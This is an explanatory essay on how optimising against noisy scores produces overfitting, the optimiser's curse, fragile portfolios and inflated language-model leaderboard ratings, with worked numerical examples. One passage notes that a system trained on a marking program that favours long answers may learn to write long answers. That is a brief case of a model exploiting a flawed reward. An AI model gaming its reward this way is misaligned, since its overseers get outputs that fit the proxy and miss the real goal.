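# Why systems optimised under noisy conditions become brittle

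## Signal, noise and brittleness

Optimising a system means adjusting it to make a measured score as good as possible. Examples include fitting a line to data, tuning a controller and training a neural network. The score nearly always depends on data or feedback that contain some noise, so it can improve either because the system has become better at its task or because it has come to match the noise. Gains from matching the noise tend to disappear when the system is used, and some turn into losses.

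Suppose an agronomist wants to predict crop yields from 80 measurements taken on each of 100 fields. One of these measurements, rainfall, affects yield, and the other 79 are unrelated to it. On a convenient scale, the yields have a variance of 5. Rainfall accounts for 4 of this, and the remaining 1 comes from pests, hail and weighing errors that none of her measurements capture. She fits a linear formula by least squares, choosing the 80 coefficients that minimise the squared errors on her 100 fields. The formula's mean squared error on those fields is about 0.2, so it seems to explain 96% of the variation. On new fields the error is about 5.2, slightly worse than the error of about 5 she would get by predicting the average yield for every field.

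The figure for new fields follows from an exact result that Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved for independent, normally distributed inputs. If the formula uses *p* inputs, including all the useful ones, and *n* observations, and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error on fresh data is

σ² × (1 + *p* / (*n* − *p* − 1)), for *p* up to *n* − 2.

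On the tuning data, the corresponding textbook value is σ² × (1 − *p*/*n*). Each free coefficient lets the formula fit some of the noise in the 100 recorded yields, whether or not its input helps predict yield. The coefficients still reflect that noise when the formula is applied to a new field with different pests and hail, where it causes errors.

| Inputs used (rainfall plus useless ones) | Error on the 100 fields | Error on new fields |
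|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 5.21 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 99.0 |

Anyone who saw only the middle column would choose 98 inputs.

The example is deliberately harsh, and useless inputs often do much less damage. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025), a study of programs that predict software defects, found that irrelevant inputs did not substantially hinder learning until they made up about 94% of the total, compared with nearly 99% in the agronomist's case. Useless inputs are sometimes even necessary. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (2012) proves that when examples are few and the relevant variables are individually weak, predictors made up mostly of irrelevant variables can be highly accurate, while any method that strictly limits their share keeps an error rate above some constant. A method that admits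 variables generously picks up more irrelevant ones, but also more of the weak relevant ones.

Once the inputs outnumber the observations, least squares can match every recorded yield exactly. Many formulas do so, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest coefficients. Belkin and colleagues show that the error on fresh data then falls again. This fall is the second half of the curve called double descent, which *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) describes as common to linear regression, kernel methods and neural networks. Even so, the agronomist's expected error with rainfall and 999 useless inputs is still about 4.7, mainly because the formula gives rainfall only a tenth of its proper weight on average.

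### The basic terms

Signal is the part of the data or feedback that is relevant to the goal and will still be relevant when the system is used. In the agronomist's case, it is the link between rainfall and yield. Noise is the part that varies without being relevant to the goal. Last year's hail affected last year's yields, but it is noise for her purpose because it has no bearing on the yields she wants to predict. Since signal must hold in the conditions of use, a pattern that is strong throughout the tuning data but breaks afterwards was never signal, and it may be impossible to tell this from the tuning data alone.

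Overfitting means improving the score on the tuning data by fitting features that do not recur in new data. The 79 useless coefficients are an example. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of tuning and the conditions of use, such as a new region, a new instrument or a change in people's behaviour. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, use the term more broadly, to include the gap between a finite sample and the population behind it. The agronomist's new fields would then count as a distribution shift even though nothing about the farming has changed. The narrower sense is more useful here, because collecting more data of the same kind closes a sampling gap but does not help with a new instrument.

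A system is brittle if it performs well under the conditions it was tuned in but loses much of that performance after a small or ordinary change. Two other faults look like brittleness from the outside, and the agronomist's formulas can illustrate all three.

If she predicts the average yield for every field, her error is 5 on both the old fields and the new ones, so the method is simply inaccurate. The 80-input formula has a different fault. Its error on new fields was 5.2 from the day she fitted it, and the 0.2 was an over-optimistic estimate of that error. The formula didn't get worse when the new figures came in; she only learned then how inaccurate it was.

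The formula with 20 inputs is the brittle one. Its error on fresh fields is 1.25, which is serviceable. But if a contractor starts reporting the 19 useless measurements in millimetres instead of centimetres, each of them varies ten times as much. The small accidental coefficients attached to them, which had been harmless, now multiply larger numbers, and the expected error rises to about 25. The error of the formula that uses only rainfall stays at 1.01.

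Wang and colleagues give a formal version. Let *h*(ξ) be the system's cost when some outside factor takes the value ξ, and let ξ₀ be the factor's true value. The system is robust over a set of possible values if

|*h*(ξ) − *h*(ξ₀)| ≤ *l* · ε whenever ξ lies within distance ε of ξ₀, and *h*(ξ) ≤ *t* for every ξ in the set.

The number *l* measures how steeply the cost can change, and *t* is the highest acceptable cost. A brittle system has a low cost under the conditions it was tuned for and a large *l*. The limit *t* excludes systems that are steady only because they always perform badly. Not every definition includes such a limit. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) treats robustness as independent of performance, so a model with equally poor results in training and testing still counts as robust. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) instead holds that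 robustness presupposes good performance under training conditions. This second definition fits brittleness better, since a system must have some performance before it can lose it.

Freiesleben and Grote also insist that robustness is robustness *to* something. A full claim of robustness includes what should stay stable, how much it may move, what changes and how far. For example, if the spread of rainfall doubles and rainfall affects yield as before, the 20-input formula's error rises only from 1.25 to 1.29, so calling the formula brittle without mentioning units would tell readers very little.

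### Where noise enters, and of what kind

Noise can enter in four places. Noise in the *inputs* distorts what the system receives. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during training, but could not grade many of the photographs taken in clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Noise in the *labels* corrupts the answers the system learns from, as when a training set records a healthy eye as diseased. Noise in the *environment's behaviour* makes the same action turn out differently on different occasions. For example, a radio link changes as objects move between transmitter and receiver. Noise in the *objective* makes the score depart from the goal, as when a marking program passes a wrong answer.

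Where the noise occurs matters for diagnosis and repair, but whether tuning can exploit it depends more on its kind. Fixed noise is drawn once and reused at every step of tuning, while resampled noise is drawn afresh at each step. The difference lies in how the tuning uses the data and may have nothing to do with the physical source. Wang and colleagues class the thermal noise in a radio receiver as irreducible randomness, which no further knowledge can remove. Yet an engineer who adjusts the receiver on a live signal gets new thermal noise at every moment, while one who works from a single recording gets the same noise each time.

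Suppose each tuning step moves a setting slightly in the direction that improves the score, and each move combines a useful push of size 1 with a noise push of typical size 10. After 10,000 steps, the useful pushes add up to 10,000. If the noise is fresh each time and zero on average, its pushes partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 10 × 100 = 1,000, a tenth of the signal. If the noise is fixed, every step repeats the same push of 10, and the sum is 100,000, ten times the signal. In practice the setting would stop moving before that, at the point where signal and fixed noise together give the best score, which can be far from the best setting for the signal alone.

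More data helps the agronomist for the same reason. With 1,000 fields instead of 100, the 80-input formula's expected error on new fields falls from 5.21 to 1.09. The formula still includes every useless input, but each coefficient is now estimated from ten times as many fields, and their independent random errors mostly cancel.

Errors cancel only if they average zero, so a second distinction is needed, between random and systematic error. A scoring error is random if, given whether the output is right, it does not depend on the task or the output, and systematic if it does. A marking program that misreads one answer in twenty by accident makes random errors. One that passes any answer longer than a page makes a systematic error, which new questions will not average out because it always favours long answers. A system trained on those scores may learn to write long answers. The distinction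 is central to training language models on noisy rewards.

### The argument in four premises

The general case for expecting fragility runs as follows.

1. The score mixes signal and noise.
2. The system is flexible enough to gain score from the noise.
3. The score does not show which gains came from signal and which from noise.
4. In use the noise is redrawn, or its link to the target changes.

Therefore the system loses part of its tuned performance in use.

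Tuning searches for the setting *x* with the highest *V*(*x*) + *N*(*x*), where *V* is the setting's true value and *N* is noise. In use, the setting delivers *V*(*x*) + *N*′(*x*), where *N*′ is new noise. Because tuning favours settings for which *N* happened to be high but does not select for high *N*′, performance in use is, on average, lower than the performance measured during tuning.

The conclusion does not give the size of the loss, and a drop in score need not mean a worse system. When the agronomist moves from rainfall alone to 20 inputs, her apparent error falls from 0.99 to 0.80 while her real error rises from 1.01 to 1.25. Most of the gap between 0.80 and 1.25 is real harm, but the rest is a harmless overestimate of how well the formula works. If she had been choosing between two equally good formulas, the winner's score might have been too high, but the choice would have done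 no damage. The argument by itself also does not establish brittleness in the strict sense, which requires a system that first works well on fresh data and then fails after a modest change.

The premises can also fail. Plentiful data weaken the second, as the 1,000 fields show. Held-out data, which are not used in tuning, partly defeat the third. Testing the 80-input formula on a hundred spare fields would have exposed its flaws at once. But held-out data only help against noise that differs between the tuning set and the held-out set. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays whose results depended partly on confounding details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. If the hooks correlate with pneumonia throughout one hospital's archive, they also do so in the held-out images from that archive, and the problem only appears when the model is tested at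 another hospital.

Such a detail is a spurious feature, an input that predicts the target in the tuning data but has no stable link to it. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) suggests treating spurious features as noise that appears in more than one example. This explains how they fit into premise 4, since redrawing the examples from the same source brings them back, and the harm appears only when the source changes.

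Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the prevalence of flu from search queries, had both problems. *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014, recounts that the service's developers searched 50 million search terms for the best matches to only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, terms unrelated to flu were bound to fit. The developers removed some by hand, including searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. The first version was "part flu detector, part winter detector", and it missed the 2009 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. Testing it on spare data from ordinary winters would probably not have revealed that fault.

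A revised version later overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that its figure for doctor visits was more than double the official one. *The Parable of Google Flu* attributes this mainly to changes in Google's search engine, which altered what people typed. The evidence is indirect because Google never published the model's 45 search terms, but the errors tracked the kinds of searches those changes would have encouraged.

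Different mechanisms depend on different premises. Picking the best-scoring of many candidates depends above all on premise 3, because a lucky candidate and a good one can have the same score. The resulting disappointment is called the optimiser's curse. Fitting noisy labels exactly requires premise 2 in its extreme form, with enough flexibility to reproduce every wrong label. Reliance on spurious features causes harm through the second half of premise 4, the changed link. Maximising a faulty proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the true goal, depends on premise 1, because the error is part of the score and stronger optimisation can pick up more of it.

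Designs for expected disturbances become brittle in a different way, which requires none of the four premises. An engineer may know exactly how often storms of each ordinary strength occur, and build the cheapest power network that survives them. Her score contains no error, so the network has gained nothing from noise, and in use it faces the storms she planned for. It is still brittle because the cheapest design has no spare line to carry the power if a digger cuts a cable on a calm day.

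## Choosing what scores best on noisy data

Picking the top scorer from many noisy measurements favours lucky candidates, so noise can raise the winning score even when nobody fits anything to the noise. The arithmetic is nearly the same whether the candidates are inputs to a formula, wheat varieties, investments or finished language models.

### Useless inputs that look useful

When there are more possible inputs than a formula can use, people often start by keeping those that correlate most strongly with the target. A useless input has a true correlation of zero, but its correlation in a sample of *n* observations varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. For the agronomist's 100 fields, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so any one useless input will rarely have a correlation as high as 0.3.

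If she tries 1,000 useless measurements, at least one probably will. The chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than *z* standard deviations from its mean is roughly e^(−*z*²/2), so among *p* independent useless inputs about *p* × e^(−*z*²/2) land that far out. This number falls to one when *z* = √(2 ln *p*), which puts the largest chance correlation at about

√(2 ln *p* / *n*).

For 1,000 inputs and 100 observations, the formula gives 0.37, which is a little too high. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) states that, for normally distributed data, the square of a single chance correlation exactly follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (*n* − 2)/2. Under that distribution, the largest of 1,000 chance correlations is typically about 0.33.

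A measurement that really explains 5% of the variation in yield has a true correlation with yield of only 0.22, and about 25 of the 1,000 useless measurements would exceed that by luck. Adding fields lowers the largest chance correlation slowly, since halving it takes four times as many fields. Adding useless measurements also raises it slowly, by only about 40% when going from 1,000 to a million.

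The problem gets worse when the search covers combinations of inputs. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulated 60 observations of 800 and then 6,400 unrelated variables. Calculated from the exact distribution, the largest correlation with the target is typically about 0.42 for 800 variables and 0.48 for 6,400. The simulations showed that the best combination of four unrelated variables can track the target much more closely than that. Anyone who finds such a combination should therefore compare it with the best that chance could produce over all combinations of that size. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution needed for this comparison and applies it to gene-expression data, which have a very large number of candidate variables.

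Researchers often skip that comparison. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman published a short demonstration of what happens when they do. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) describes the practice he had in mind, in which researchers select variables with one analysis and then fit a second model to the same data using only those variables. Freedman's data were pure noise, a grid of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns. One column was the target and the other 50 were inputs.

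On average, fifty useless inputs will appear to explain about half the variation in 100 observations. A standard significance test on the full formula accounts for the number of inputs, so on average the result is not significant. Now suppose the analyst keeps only the inputs whose coefficients would be that large by chance at most one time in four. Twelve or thirteen will typically remain. If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, these keep about 72% of the apparent fit, so the smaller formula still seems to explain about 36% of the variation. The same test on this formula gives a probability below one in a thousand of fitting so well by chance, because it doesn't account for the inputs the analyst discarded.

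*Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) repeated the exercise on 1,000 smaller grids of 40 rows and 21 columns, fitting all 1,048,576 linear models to each. Its abstract describes Freedman's finding as common whenever the number of data points is similar to the number of variables. The second fit misleads because its data contain the same noise that guided the selection. If the second fit used 100 fresh rows, the same dozen inputs would explain about 13% of the variation, and the test would again show no significant relationship.

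A cleverer screening method cannot always rescue the analyst. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, proved conditions that any method must meet to identify exactly which inputs are relevant, no matter how much computing power it uses. The proof rests on a counting argument known as Fano's method, and a simplified version goes like this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are relevant, with equal weights, and together they explain half the variation in the target. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, so naming the right one takes about 78 bits of information. Each noisy observation supplies at most

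½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits, which here is half a bit. The analyst needs about 156 observations. With only 100, and no prior reason to favour one set over another, every possible method names a wrong set at least a third of the time.

Each relevant input's correlation must also exceed the highest correlation that any irrelevant input reaches by chance, so the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the weakest relevant coefficient. The task is much easier without noise. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* reviews results showing that exact recovery is then possible with fewer observations than inputs, even if the relevant inputs are a fixed fraction of the total.

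Failing to find the exact set does not always matter, since formulas made up mostly of irrelevant inputs can sometimes predict well. It matters most to someone who reads the selected inputs as a list of causes, or who will pay to measure them for years.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing among finished options by their estimated value favours overestimates, just as screening correlations does. Decision analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen project will tend to disappoint even if every estimate is right on average.

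The proof takes a few lines. Let each option have a true value μ and an estimate *V* whose errors average zero. Let *B* be the option that is truly best and *W* the one with the highest estimate. Then *V*(*W*) is at least as large as *V*(*B*), because *W* has the highest estimate, and μ(*W*) is at most μ(*B*), because *B* is truly best. Subtracting gives

*V*(*W*) − μ(*W*) ≥ *V*(*B*) − μ(*B*).

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of *B*, which averages zero because which option is *B* depends only on the true values. The average disappointment, on the left-hand side, therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the errors can never change which option wins. The proof works for error distributions of any shape, even if the errors are correlated between options.

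The average disappointment is larger when the options' true values are closer together. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average, though choosing that option does no harm. When the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At three units apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07.

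The disappointment figures for separated options come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their article. Because of an error in their simulation program, the original had given 0.22 for options one unit apart, less than half the correct value.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) also draws on work about the winner's curse, the better-known version from auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field whose value none of them knows exactly, the one that most overestimates it is likely to win. The optimiser's curse can affect a single analyst with no rival bidders.

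Choosing among more options shows how the curse combines inflated scores with real losses. Suppose the agronomist tests 100 wheat varieties and will recommend one. Their true yields, rescaled for convenience, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She grows each variety on one plot, and differences in soil and drainage add an independent error with standard deviation 2.

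Measured yields vary because of both true differences and noise, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variety will score about 5.6 above the mean. True differences account for only 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, of the variance in the scores. On average, then, only a fifth of the winner's lead is real, and its true yield is about 1.1 above the mean.

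| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 9.7 |

The winning score rises as the measurements get noisier, so a reader who saw only the second column might conclude that the noisiest trial had found the best wheat. Planting sixteen plots per variety instead of one would cut the error from 2 to 0.5, which would double the winner's true value and halve its score.

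The agronomist still gains from choosing the top scorer, since a variety picked at random is worth 0 on average. Only errors that differ between varieties affect the choice. A wet season that raises every plot's yield by the same amount makes all the scores too high but doesn't change which variety scores highest.

Testing more varieties helps her, but the winner's true value rises much less than its score. With 10,000 varieties and the same one-plot trials, the score rises from 5.6 to 8.6, while the true value rises from 1.1 to 1.7. This gain depends on the errors being normally distributed. If trials occasionally produce enormous errors, testing more varieties can turn up more of those errors without improving her choice.

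### Shrinking the estimates

If only a fifth of the winner's lead is real, the obvious correction is to multiply the lead by a fifth. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that does this. Suppose the true values have mean *m* and variance τ², and each measurement adds an independent error with variance σ². The covariance between a true value and its score is τ², because the error has no connection with the true value. The variance of the scores is τ² + σ². The best straight-line prediction of the true value from the score *V* has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the scores, which gives

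adjusted estimate = *m* + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (*V* − *m*).

If both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the adjusted score equals the average true value of all options with the same unadjusted score. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean.

The formula needs no term for the number of varieties tested, even though testing more of them increases the disappointment, because the agronomist already knows the winning variety's score. Given that score, the other 99 scores add no information about the variety's true yield, and neither does the fact that they were lower. The adjusted estimate is right on average for any variety that scores 5.6, including one that came first.

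When all the measurements are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agronomist recommends the same variety with a lower forecast. When reliability varies, shrinkage can change the choice. If one variety scores 3 in a trial with error 2 and another scores 1 in a trial with error 0.5, shrinkage turns the first score into 0.6 and the second into 0.8, so the second variety is the better choice. If 50 varieties have accurate trials and 50 have poor ones, the highest raw score nearly always comes from a poor trial, and that variety is worth about 1. Choosing the highest adjusted estimate instead gives one worth about 2.

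All this assumes that she knows *m*, τ² and σ². If she thought the true yields had a standard deviation of 2 when it was really 1, she would shrink the winning score only by half and predict a yield of 2.8 when the right estimate was 1.1. She can estimate τ² from the trial itself by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores, which here gives 5 − 4 = 1. But with 100 varieties, the measured variance of the scores is typically off by about 0.7, so her multiplier could easily be 0.07 or 0.3 when the right one is 0.2.

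The shape of the distribution matters too. If most varieties are ordinary and one is a breakthrough, a formula that assumes a normal distribution will attribute most of the breakthrough's high score to luck.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar analysis that its author published independently a year after Smith and Winkler. That article, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", also used a hierarchical model, which treats the options as draws from a common population.

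An alternative that requires no assumptions about the population is to measure the winner again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) links this to cross-validation, which judges models on held-out data. The error in a second plot of the winning wheat had no influence on the choice, so the plot's yield is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate. That is no longer true if the new yields are also used to choose. If the agronomist replants the ten best varieties and again recommends the highest scorer, its second score will also be too high, though by less than the first.

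### When disappointment becomes brittleness

The recommended wheat is not as good as its score suggests, but it is still better than average, and the selection doesn't make it likely to fail in a dry year. When an optimiser chooses from a fixed list, errors in the estimates can only make it pass over good candidates, but they determine the design itself when it can combine candidates in any proportion.

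Portfolio choice is the classic case. In the mean-variance method that Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together. The method then finds the holdings *x* that maximise

*x*ᵀμ − (γ/2) *x*ᵀΣ*x*,

where μ lists the average returns, Σ is the table of variances and covariances, and γ measures the investor's dislike of risk. The answer is *x* = Σ⁻¹μ/γ. The investor has to put estimates in place of the true μ and Σ, and the usual source is past returns.

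*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) illustrates the result with two assets that each return 8% a year on average, with a volatility (standard deviation) of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. They are almost the same investment, so the best plan is to put half the money in each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the method puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second. A negative holding is a short sale, in which the investor borrows an asset and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less.

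The recommendation would be correct if the estimates were accurate. If two assets move almost in step and one really returns a percentage point more, buying that one and short-selling the other earns the difference at very little risk, so a large position makes sense. But here the estimated difference is an error, and the optimiser has built the whole portfolio around it.

The true properties of the two portfolios follow from the same numbers.

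| | Half in each | 635% and −535% |
|---|---|---|
| Return expected from the estimates | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| Actual average return | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Actual volatility | 19.9% | 25.9% |
| Average return if the first asset's falls to 7% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| Volatility if the correlation falls to 0.95 | 19.7% | 42.0% |

The first two rows show ordinary disappointment. The third shows some harm, since the investor takes on more risk for the same return. The last two show brittleness. The extreme portfolio is mediocre but tolerable under the conditions that held when the investor chose it. A one-point fall in one asset's return removes four fifths of its profit, and a small fall in the correlation raises its volatility by more than half. The equal split hardly changes in either case.

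This happens because the factor Σ⁻¹ divides an error in the estimated returns by the variance of the combination of assets that the error affects. In the example, the combination "first asset minus second" has 199 times less variance than "first plus second", after scaling both to the same size. An error in the difference between the two returns therefore moves the holdings 199 times as far as an equal error in their sum. The optimiser responds most strongly where the apparent risk is smallest. Among similar assets, the combinations with the least apparent risk are the differences between them, and estimates of those differences from past data have the largest errors relative to their size.

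In 1989 Richard Michaud described mean-variance optimisers as "error maximizers". His argument extends the optimiser's curse from a single choice to every holding at once. The method gives the most weight to assets with high estimated returns, low estimated variances and low estimated correlations with the rest. These estimates are also the most likely to be too favourable.

### Optimised portfolios against equal weights

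The best-known test of how much this matters with real assets is the published version of the 2006 draft. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of portfolio choice with putting an equal share, 1/*N*, into each of *N* assets, a rule that needs no estimates. It used seven sets of monthly returns, including American industries, national stock indexes and portfolios sorted by company size. In the main analysis, each method chose each month's holdings using the previous 120 months of returns. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal weights on any of three measures: return relative to risk, value to a risk-averse investor, and the amount of trading required.

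The draft gives figures for ten sectors of the American S&P 500 index plus the market as a whole. Its main measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The mean-variance portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data used to choose it, about twice the 0.19 of an equally weighted portfolio, but only 0.08 in the months after each choice. For some of the datasets, the draft reports absurdly large holdings of many thousands of per cent of the investor's wealth.

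Comparing 0.38 with 0.08 exaggerates how much the investor lost through poor estimates. The draft treats 0.38 as the result without estimation error, but the portfolio was chosen to do well on the same returns used to score it, so the optimiser's curse has inflated the figure. Nobody could have earned 0.38 even with perfect knowledge of the long-run averages. The comparison with equal weights does not have this problem, since 0.08 and 0.19 both come from months that were not used to choose the portfolio.

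DeMiguel and colleagues also derived how much data an optimiser needs. Take the simplest case, in which the investor knows all the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the average returns, from *M* months of data. Estimation error then costs *N*/(2γ*M*) in expected value, since each of the *N* averages adds an equal share of error and each share shrinks as the data grow. The equal-weight rule has a different cost. It gives up the difference between the best possible Sharpe ratio, *S*, and its own, *S*ₑ, which amounts to (*S*² − *S*ₑ²)/(2γ). Optimising pays only if

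*S*² − *S*ₑ² > *N*/*M*.

With 25 assets, a best possible monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.20 and an equal-weight ratio of 0.12, the investor needs 977 months of data, or about 81 years. An investor who must also estimate the covariances needs even more. For values typical of the American stock market, the draft's estimate is more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50.

Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a popular retelling in which investors should wait until the year 2500 before using the mathematics, and finds that the academic evidence behind it is less clear-cut. The 500 years apply to 50 assets and to the plain method, which uses past averages without adjustment. The formula implies that optimising should work with few assets, long records and a large true advantage over equal weights. In the draft, several optimised portfolios did better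 than equal weights on the dataset with only three assets, although the differences were not statistically significant.

Several of the 14 methods allowed for estimation error by using shrinkage, which pulls each asset's average return towards a common value, but most of these improved only slightly on the plain method. The draft's explanation is that the weight on the common value, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.66, was too low and left the holdings much too close to the extreme ones. The agronomist had the same difficulty with τ², but here the optimiser also multiplies whatever error remains.

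Cruder remedies worked better. One ignored average returns, sought the portfolio with the least variance and banned short sales. In the draft, it had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six datasets reported, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. The ban is a form of shrinkage, since it changes the holdings in the same way as raising the estimated returns of the assets that the optimiser would otherwise have sold short. The methods found to be "not consistently better" than equal weights therefore include some that were roughly as good and others that were far worse.

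Later research has mostly confirmed the finding, but with more exceptions. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no method beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, but more methods won some of the time. On one set of 24 assets, the plain mean-variance portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42 after trading costs, against 0.19 for equal weights. On a set of 11 industry assets, its ratio was 0.06, against 0.22 for equal weights.

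Even the favourable case depends on the performance measure. For the same 24 assets, Gelmini and Uberti also calculated the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of each strategy, a measure that penalises very large swings more heavily. By that measure, the mean-variance portfolio was significantly worse than equal weights, at 0.34% a month against 0.80%. Longer estimation windows and less frequent trading reduced its costs but did not make any method consistently best. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* likewise notes that the performance of methods designed to reduce estimation risk depends on sample size.

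The evidence supports Michaud's argument about the plain method under realistic amounts of data, but it does not show that optimisation is useless. An investor who limits how far the holdings can respond to the estimates avoids most of the damage, and does about as well as one who follows a rule that uses no data.

### Picking the best of many language models

Companies that build language models face the wheat problem each time they prepare a release. Training usually leaves them with several versions of similar quality, and they choose one partly on test scores. From 2023, one of the most influential tests was Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site used a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings, which contained some random error because each model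 received a limited number of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Most of the researchers had links with universities or with Cohere, a company whose models competed on the site, and the paper discloses that several of them had submitted models to the site.

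To measure the effect of luck alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One received a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation of the error is about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would then be rated about 20 points too high on average.

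Real versions differ in quality, which makes the published estimates harder to interpret. In a second test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, so part of it probably reflects a true difference in how much visitors liked the answers. A company that finds and releases the better version has improved its product, at least for visitors to the site, and only the part of its lead that came from luck is spurious.

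The paper's simulations do not separate the two parts, and the paper reports the total gain inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a summary of the findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the detailed account. Both are larger than random error of 11 points could produce by itself. The mathematical claim that the highest of several noisy ratings is, on average, higher than a single rating is safer, because it is another case of the optimiser's curse. Companies that could test in private therefore had an advantage over those that submitted one model and accepted the result.

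How long the advantage lasted would depend on how the site counted votes after release. If it rated the released model only on new votes, the lucky part of the score would disappear, just as a second plot gives an unbiased estimate of the winning wheat's yield. If it kept the earlier votes in the total, new ones would gradually dilute the luck. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three versions at a time. Readers could then see how many candidates a winner had beaten and how widely the scores varied, which is the information needed for shrinkage.

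Private testing also gave companies more of the site's prompts. To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with varying amounts of it. As the share of data from the site rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Unlike a lucky score, a gain from this training would recur in fresh votes from the same visitors for as long as they asked the same kinds of question.

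## Fitting noisy labels exactly

A model with enough free parameters can reproduce every label in its training data, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation. The wrong labels are fixed noise, meaning they stay the same throughout training. Noise that is resampled during training is much harder to fit and can even make a model more stable.

Classical learning theory predicts that a model which fits noisy data exactly will do badly on new data. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which that prediction fails. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and others showed that neural networks could memorise large numbers of wrong labels without the expected collapse in test accuracy. In 2020 Peter Bartlett and others analysed the same effect in linear regression and named it benign overfitting.

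### How a perfect fit can be harmless

The agronomist's formula with 999 useless inputs fitted every yield but predicted badly, because each useless input varied as much as rainfall and the formula used them in place of rainfall. Suppose she instead has 10,000 useless inputs that barely vary. On her scale, each has a variance of 0.001, while rainfall has a variance of 4. Of the formulas that match all 100 yields exactly, she again chooses the one with the smallest coefficients.

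Rainfall now gets about 98% of its proper weight, because small coefficients on the useless inputs cannot reproduce its effect. Those inputs, with 10,000 small coefficients, fit everything rainfall leaves unexplained, including all the noise in her data. On a new field their contributions mostly cancel and add only about 0.01 to the expected squared error. The total is about 1.02, against 1.01 for the formula that uses rainfall alone.

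A classifier can get the same result more crudely by giving the right answer everywhere except at the exact training points with wrong labels. New inputs almost never coincide with those points, so its test accuracy is nearly perfect.

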